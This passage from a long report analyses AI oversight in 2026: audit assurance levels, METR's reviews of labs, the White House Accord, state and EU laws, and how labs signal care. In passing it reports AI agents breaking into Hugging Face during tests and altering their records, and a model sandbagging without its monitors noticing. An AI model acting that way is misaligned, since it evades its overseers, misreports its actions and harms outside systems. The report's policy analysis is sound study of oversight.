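The same finding means different things at different levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. It would need AAL-3 to say that the company had run no large training job in secret.

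Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They link AAL-4 to arms control, because a government checking a rival country's promises has to assume that the rival will cheat if it can.

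Where METR's work belongs on this scale is a matter of judgement, and people could reasonably move an entry up or down.

| METR's work | Closest level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | AAL-1 | Private documents, but one staff interview and much reliance on the company's answers |
| Reviews of March and May 2026 | AAL-1 | Judged a written argument about particular models |
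| Four-company report, May 2026 | AAL-1, with some of AAL-2's breadth | Covered internal use of AI, but each company supplied the information |
| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | AAL-2 for access, on one subject | Eleven weeks with internal data, though Anthropic could withhold some of it |

None of this work would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive. METR's agreement therefore means only that the argument holds up if the company has been honest with METR. This is not a criticism of METR, since Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today. Their proposal has three METR employees among its many co-authors, so it is not a fully independent standard for judging METR.

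An audit also goes out of date, because a company can change a filter or a monitoring rule the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can cut

An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it examines has a reason not to upset them. METR avoids that dependence by relying on donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies, which is hard to avoid, and a company could make METR's work more difficult by withdrawing that access.

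METR depends on the companies for access, which is hard to replace. It says its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the four-company project and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for challenging the companies' redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out such claims is good editing, but an organisation in METR's position may come to judge unflattering claims shaky too often. A reader commenting on the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

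The companies also choose their own reviewers in most cases. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice, which is better than leaving it to managers alone. When the August report came out, Mowshowitz noted that the trust could ask for a review but had not. METR later reviewed two of the report's sections. Its list of publications includes no review of the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had just corrected an earlier rating.

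Companies' power over the text has varied between projects. In 2025 Anthropic reviewed the whole text before publication and chose not to alter it. In the four-company project, the companies controlled their own facts but could not block the report. In November Anthropic could cut any private fact but no conclusion about risk. The last two arrangements are better than the first because the company cannot stop reviewers from publishing an unwelcome conclusion. Companies should still have to let reviewers report every refusal and withdrawal.

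Brundage and colleagues propose further protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from a job at an AI company, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a body that inspects auditors and withdraws accreditation from bad ones, as a similar board does for the accountants who audit American public companies.

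There are probably too few qualified reviewers. In the roughly six weeks from 22 September, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of the August risk report, a test of OpenAI's monitoring, and the assessment of Anthropic. That is a lot of work for an organisation whose website lists about two dozen technical staff, and it covered only two companies.

Money is a smaller obstacle to outside audits than finding qualified people. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. Even several times that would be a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026. It takes longer to find people who understand frontier models, know how to investigate a company and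 do not already work for an AI developer.

### The White House Accord

Six companies now need auditors at the same time. Under the White House Accord they signed in September, each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
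3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

This structure is sensible and resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Each layer checks the one before it, so if the control team is lazy, an internal checker, an outsider and some directors each have a chance to catch the problem. The first layer covers training as well as release, which matters because the summer's break-ins all happened during tests inside the labs or at their partners.

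The third layer has a narrow scope, however, because an auditor can check whether controls operate as intended without checking whether they are sufficient. If a company decides to monitor a tenth of its agents and does so faithfully, its auditor could give it a clean report even though the other nine-tenths run unmonitored. The accord sets no common test, as Business Standard notes, and provides for no government-appointed auditor. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, so for now they will write much of what their auditors check.

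The four layers also don't require anyone to publish what the auditor finds. The reports go to the board committee, whose members already have a right to the company's secrets. Directors may well act on a bad report, but a customer or a neighbouring business will not know it exists.

The White House announced dates on 3 December, Reuters reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor alignment in critical areas. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of these dates is a deadline for a finished audit. In early December, less than four weeks before the deadline for hiring an auditor, none of the six companies seems to have publicly named one.

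METR does not accept payment for its work, so it is not an obvious candidate for hire. The wording allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company might count a continuing arrangement with METR or a similar group. Otherwise the signatories will presumably pay commercial firms, which brings back the problem of auditors depending on their clients. Readers can judge any future appointment by who pays the firm, how much time it has, which of the four assurance levels its access resembles, and whether it may publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

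The accord has no legal force. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name any members or explain how it would work.

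Even so, the accord could matter. All six companies have publicly made the same promise with a set date, so it would be easy to notice if one had no auditor on 1 January. The accord also leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Such a law would cost less for companies that had already hired auditors, and lawmakers would have some experience to draw on.

### Evaluators who stay

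The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September would go beyond the accord, because they would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In November McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this plan, though he thought it showed well why evaluators were a good idea. He did not name the evaluators in his statement or describe the terms they would work under.

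Visiting reviewers have to know what to ask, which is the argument for embedding people in a lab. METR learned about the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning because the subject was on its list. Someone who attended meetings and read internal channels might find a problem that no outsider had thought of. At OpenAI, other staff had seen the message board in June, and an evaluator who moved between teams might have told the leaders about it when they were handling the July alarm.

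Embedded evaluators could also catch changes that happen between formal reviews. If they had the same access as employees, that access would approach AAL-3 in some respects. But ordinary employees cannot see everything. Anthropic limits who may read its most sensitive material, and an evaluator with a junior engineer's permissions would learn less than METR did in its eleven weeks.

People who spend months in a company's office also tend to adopt its outlook. They make friends there, hear the company's reasons every day and may hope for a job. Bank regulators have long had the same problem with examiners posted inside banks. Fixed terms, pay from outside the company and a temporary ban on joining it afterwards would reduce the risk.

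Evaluators' freedom to report their findings publicly will matter as much as their access. An evaluator who can report a serious fault only to the company's managers is no more useful to the public than an employee. The November terms, which let the company remove confidential details but not alter the conclusion, are a reasonable minimum. Embedded evaluators would also need the right to announce immediately that the company had cut off their access, since a company is most likely to do so when they have found something.

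## What the law requires labs to publish

Several laws now require the largest developers to publish documents they used to publish voluntarily. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine AI developers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. By contrast, the White House Accord has no legal force, and METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it.

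### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

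A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, decides whether its protections are adequate, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages the risk from models it uses in-house. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how safe a model has to be. The company writes its own rules, and breaking them violates the law. It can change them, even to drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

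With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It can include this summary in a system card. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

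A company must publish these reports only when it makes a model available for others to use. Giving an outside tester access or using the model in-house does not count, so the law does not require a public report on a model like Anthropic's Model 2. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

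The ban on false statements covers any materially false or misleading statement a frontier developer makes about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The wording doesn't limit the ban to formal reports, so a company's blog post could presumably break the law, and so could an exaggerated warning. A statement doesn't break the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can sue, whereas investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

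Companies may redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later check whether a redaction hid something that contradicted the public version.

The law also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report such dangers anonymously within the company and send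 monthly updates to whoever made the report.

But "covered employee" means someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger may have only the protection of California's general law, which mainly protects people who report violations. The provision also does not mention journalists. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

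### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same coverage thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, and nearly the same duties to publish.

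New York has stricter deadlines and penalties. California gives a company 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense, and it can write further rules, including on what companies must disclose after an incident. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners before they operate a frontier model in the state.

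The final version of New York's RAISE Act omits earlier drafts' provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The White House Accord does not require its signatories to publish their audits, so a signatory large enough to be covered by the Illinois law will have about a year of private audits before its first public one.

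### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use, according to *Chapter V*, a copy of this part of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

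Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission had experts draw up a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. A signatory gives the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, but the public may see only summaries.

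| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue, for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| What the public sees | Framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where the risk calls for them |
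| What only officials see | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

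Only the European fines rise with a company's turnover. The 3% limit exceeds the fixed sum of €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. *Article 101* also lets the European Commission fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers, refuses access to a model for testing, or ignores an order to take safety measures. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account what the company promised under the Code.

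### How OpenAI translated its policy

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the fuller framework it keeps for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said the new document dealt with specific legal duties, while the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

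The legal document restates much of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The High and Critical thresholds for biology and hacking become Tier 2 and Tier 3, with the same 2021 baseline for biological help to novices. But the legal document covers much smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework starts at thousands of deaths.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger in 2025, but the legal document lists harmful manipulation because the EU Code requires signatories to consider it. The entry has no tiers, so it doesn't specify a level of manipulation that would stop a launch. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will do more against influence operations than testing beforehand, which may be right.

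OpenAI also added tiers for loss of control, most of which it describes as provisional. A model reaches Tier 2 if it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI later found that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, which is relevant to the detection criterion.

The legal version is weaker on the top tier. It omits OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist. It says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but lets the company decide what is acceptable.

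Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This lets the company experiment with the policy without asking lawyers whether each sentence creates a liability, but it also makes the policy's voluntary promises harder to enforce. If only the legal document counts as the company's framework, breaking a promise in the policy may not violate SB 53. Falsely claiming to have kept the promise probably would, because the law's ban on false statements covers everything a company says about managing catastrophic risk.

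### The attack that nobody had to report

The best-known AI incident of the year, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, happened about six months after California's SB 53 took effect. At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law's incident rule, according to Mission Local.

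Arnold and Llerena explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). California, New York and Illinois all recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death or bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all, particularly the last.

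Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had altered some of their records. This strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI, though it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection that a company has to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though the report is meant to start an investigation.

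Officials would have learned little even from a compulsory report. California requires the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary account was far more informative and gave dates for each missed warning. The state keeps the reports from the public and, starting in 2027, gives the legislature an anonymised yearly summary.

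California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the attack. Mission Local also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the assembly's privacy committee, who said in August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the attack.

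### Europe and the research exemption

The European Commission may be the first to act. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say it plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a French news article, reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and had the answers by 24 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since.

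The companies have a serious legal defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The summer's attacks took place during tests, and some of the models were not yet on sale.

In October, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but considers that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission says this happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Some lawyers disagree and think the Act covers only models already on the market.

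The Commission's reading makes practical sense, because an AI agent that breaks into a firm's servers does the same damage whether or not the model is for sale. The text supports this reading less clearly, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on whether the test went well. The Commission has a stronger argument for models that were already on sale when the company tested them, because that research did not come "before" the model reached the market. It can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development as well as from sale. A court may have to decide, and until it does, companies cannot be sure which internal tests the Act covers.

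### What legal duties do to candour

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, argues that the law should first make companies produce evidence through disclosure, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Two people who worked on the Carnegie guide have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Their moves are no reason to dismiss the argument, but light rules that rely on company expertise benefit both companies.

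Legal duties to report incidents also make candour less of a disadvantage, since a company's rivals have to report theirs too. How strongly a duty discourages companies from hiding incidents depends on the fine and the chance of getting caught. If a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will discover an unreported incident, its expected fine in California is at most $100,000, much less than a delayed launch would cost. In Europe, at the same odds, the expected fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion could reach €60 million. The American laws probably work more through embarrassment and the risk of a public lawsuit than through fines.

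The first drawback of these duties is that they give a company a reason to promise less in its framework, since it must obey what it writes there. OpenAI's legal framework says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a commitment it could hardly break. The document is full of phrases such as "where appropriate", and OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to it. Companies hedged before 2026 too, so nobody can show that the law caused this. But the firmer and more informative promises will probably be in the voluntary document, where they are harder to enforce.

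Companies may also look less hard for problems. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use but sets no minimum for what a company must assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this rewards a company for skipping the assessment or doing it badly. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents has the same weakness, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic found its fourth case only after searching again, and a company that never searches can avoid triggering the deadline. New York's test of reasonable belief helps a little, because a company can't delay by refusing to reach a formal conclusion, but the test still applies only once the company knows the facts.

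These duties therefore work best when outsiders can see the event that triggers them. A company cannot hide a product launch, so anyone can check whether a transparency report came with it. Duties that depend on what a company finds in its own systems need a minimum standard for searching, and ideally an auditor to check that the search took place. Of the three states, only Illinois will require such an auditor.

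### Bills before Congress

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would give a legal basis to the evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

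None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could continue to go further. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

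## Showing a safety record to people who cannot verify it

California now requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, so having one no longer helps anyone tell a careful lab from a careless one. In general, anything a lab says or does to show that it is careful is evidence only to the extent that a careless lab would have been less likely to say or do it.

### How much a signal is worth

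Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the lab then pledges to put safety first. Suppose also that 95 per cent of careful labs and 80 per cent of careless ones would make that pledge. The chance that this lab is careful then rises from 50 per cent to only about 54 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.54).

Now suppose the lab instead does something expensive, such as holding back a finished product, which 60 per cent of careful labs and 10 per cent of careless ones would do. The chance that the lab is careful rises to about 86 per cent (0.60 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.86). If the lab doesn't hold the product back, the chance falls only to about 31 per cent (0.40 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.31), because 40 per cent of careful labs wouldn't either.

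On these figures, ten pledges would count for slightly less than one expensive act, even if the pledges were independent. In practice, a careless lab that makes one easy pledge will probably make the other nine.

Such an act is a costly signal, meaning one that is easier for a careful company to send than for a careless one. Expense alone isn't enough. An advertising campaign about safety costs both kinds of company the same, so outsiders learn from it mainly that the company has money.

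*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory to AI. It describes four types of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost. The cases from 2026 fit these types only roughly.

| Type | When the sender pays | CSET's AI examples | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Anthropic's safety goals with deadlines |
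| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | OpenAI's rebuilt training environments |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | Continuing checks on AI systems, and tools that account for the use of chips | The computing power OpenAI spends on monitoring |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn the money back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Anthropic's free credits for Project Glasswing, which may win customers |

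CSET also compared two signals from AI companies. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers received it well, but CSET thought it did little to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors. Google, for instance, created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews. CSET was more impressed that Anthropic had given up revenue by delaying its chatbot, Claude. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

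*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds the useful question of how hard it would be for a company to send a signal without doing what the signal stands for. A company can write a long system card about shallow tests, but withholding a model is harder to fake because the company gives up the revenue from selling it.

Even an honest signal can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the problems it describes seem to apply to companies too. The gains from breaking a promise may outgrow the penalty, so the risk of a scandal may deter a lab when its lead is worth $1 billion but not when it is worth $100 billion. A lab's intentions may also change, because new people take charge or the same people want different things once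 they have more power.

Patell and Guest therefore also look for actions that would make a promise difficult or impossible to break later, which they call "foreclosure guarantees". Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards was not a foreclosure guarantee, and the company revised the promise before keeping it required a sacrifice.

### Why a clean record can mislead

A lab with no known incidents looks safer than one with several. Whether it is safer depends on how incidents become known.

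Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 100 careful labs and 100 careless ones. Twenty of the careful labs have a serious incident and 90 per cent of those 20 report it, so 18 labs report an incident and 82 report none. Sixty of the careless labs have one, but only 20 per cent of those 60 report it, so 12 report an incident and 88 report none. A lab with no reported incident is therefore slightly more likely to be careless, and an outsider who started from even odds should put the chance that it is careful at about 48 per cent (82 ÷ 170).

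A lab that *does* report an incident has a 60 per cent chance of being careful (18 ÷ 30). With these incident rates, a clean record is evidence that a lab is careful only if careless labs report more than 30 per cent of their incidents.

Now suppose outsiders would detect 90 per cent of incidents at both kinds of lab, whatever the labs chose to report. They would find incidents at 18 careful labs and 54 careless ones, leaving 82 and 46 with clean records. A clean record would raise the chance that a lab is careful to about 64 per cent (82 ÷ 128). A detected incident would lower it to 25 per cent (18 ÷ 72).

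So how an incident was discovered can matter as much as the incident itself. Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins that the companies it reached had not noticed, whereas Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI knew about it. Judged only by how they were discovered, Anthropic's incidents are better evidence of care, though a company that looks hard for its faults may still have too many.

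Outside detection also helps careful labs more than praise does. Without it, a lab that has had no incidents can't show outsiders that it differs from a lab that never looked for them. A careful lab therefore has a selfish reason to want every developer inspected, including itself.

### What a lab can offer instead

To be believed, a lab can offer several things besides a clean record. Ideally, each would be expensive for a careless lab, easy for outsiders to check and hard to undo, but none does well on all three.

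| Means | Cost to a careless lab | What outsiders can check | How the lab could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model | Lost sales | That it isn't on sale, but seldom why | Release it, though the lost sales stay lost |
| A trust that elects most directors | Less control of the board | Legal powers and appointments | With enough votes, depending on the company's charter |
| Full risk reports for 200 staff | A greater chance of exposure | Little, unless staff speak | Change the policy |
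| Protection for staff who speak | A greater chance of exposure | Contracts, and the experience of former staff | Change the terms for new staff |
| Tests registered in advance | No freedom to pick the best result | The plan against the published result | Drop the plan, which people would notice |
| Cryptographic commitment | Very little | That a document has not changed | Never reveal the document |
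| Hardware attestation | Engineering work, and less room to cheat | Which software ran on a particular chip | Do the work on other chips |

### Delayed releases and lost sales

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose not to release it. According to NDTV, Amodei said an early launch could have pushed other companies to release their own models without proper safety checks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after it had lost the chance to lead the market.

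This was a strong signal for its time. A careless start-up would have been unlikely to give up first place in a new market, and Anthropic could not get that place back by changing its mind later. But outsiders have to take the company's word for how good the model was and why Anthropic waited. The decision is also weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026, now a far larger company with investors to satisfy.

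Outsiders learn less about a lab from a delay that somebody else requested. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to reports cited in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A careless lab might well have done the same to avoid a fight with the government.

University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* points out that Anthropic voluntarily withheld Claude Mythos Preview and still published a 244-page system card for it. But Anthropic was selling Fable two months later. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* finds Anthropic's actions understandable, but it puts the cynics' question as "if Mythos is so dangerous, why even release Fable in the first place". The filters partly answer that question. Still, a careless lab would tolerate a two-month delay much more easily than a two-year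 one, particularly if the delay brought it publicity.

The size of the sacrifice also depends on how rich the company is. Mowshowitz records that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a withheld model would have added 10 per cent to sales (an invented figure), each month of delay would cost about $560 million. That is less than half of one per cent of the roughly $132 billion the company held in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The company would probably lose more from customers who switch to a competitor and stay there.

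A lab can also withhold a model from customers while its own researchers go on using it. The lab gives up sales but keeps its lead in research, and the risks from internal use continue. Delaying a training run is a bigger sacrifice because it slows the next model too. For that reason, Anthropic's two-month postponement in November is a better signal than most delayed launches. But outsiders will find a delayed training run harder to check, since they can't see when training starts.

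### Anthropic's trust and its limits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law doesn't make these directors accountable to the public. The company created the trust to supply that accountability. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

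The trust has used this power. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes the announcement in a discussion of how much influence the trust really has.

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to act through the directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They also can't veto Anthropic's safety policy. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust.

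The founders hold power separately through their company, Founder LLC. Its single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, leaving 49.9 per cent for ordinary shareholders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast that vote.

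Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier made a similar objection, pointing out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The share structure has changed since then, but in both cases the trust is strongest when the people it is supposed to restrain disagree with each other.

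Founder control could last a long time. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' special share disappears only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row and a 450-day transition has then passed. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If he is right, the most important decisions will have been made before the trust is free of founder control.

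Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

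The trust is better evidence of care than the founders' special voting shares. Founders who cared only about money would be reluctant to let outsiders choose most of the directors, and anyone can read the terms in the prospectus. Special voting shares are common among technology founders. They protect Anthropic from investors who want faster growth, but they would protect a reckless founder just as well. The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which reduces what they gain from winning a race, though the remaining fifth would still be a fortune.

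Legal powers can fail when people try to use them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they acted against popular founders. The most convincing evidence of their independence would be a case in which they stopped a disputed launch, but no such case seems to be public.

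### Staff who can speak

Anthropic promises its full risk reports to 200 employees, just under 4 per cent of the roughly 5,300 it had in September 2026. Everyone with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted version.

Even a small group of readers can make deception risky. If each of 200 readers has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a serious falsehood, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87). If fear of the consequences cuts each reader's chance to 0.1 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 18 per cent, and the company would need about 2,000 readers to bring it back to 87 per cent. Protecting the people who already have the report may therefore do more good than showing it to a few hundred others.

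Colleagues are not really independent, because they hear the same arguments and many own shares that would fall in value after a scandal. The chance of exposure is therefore probably lower than calculated here.

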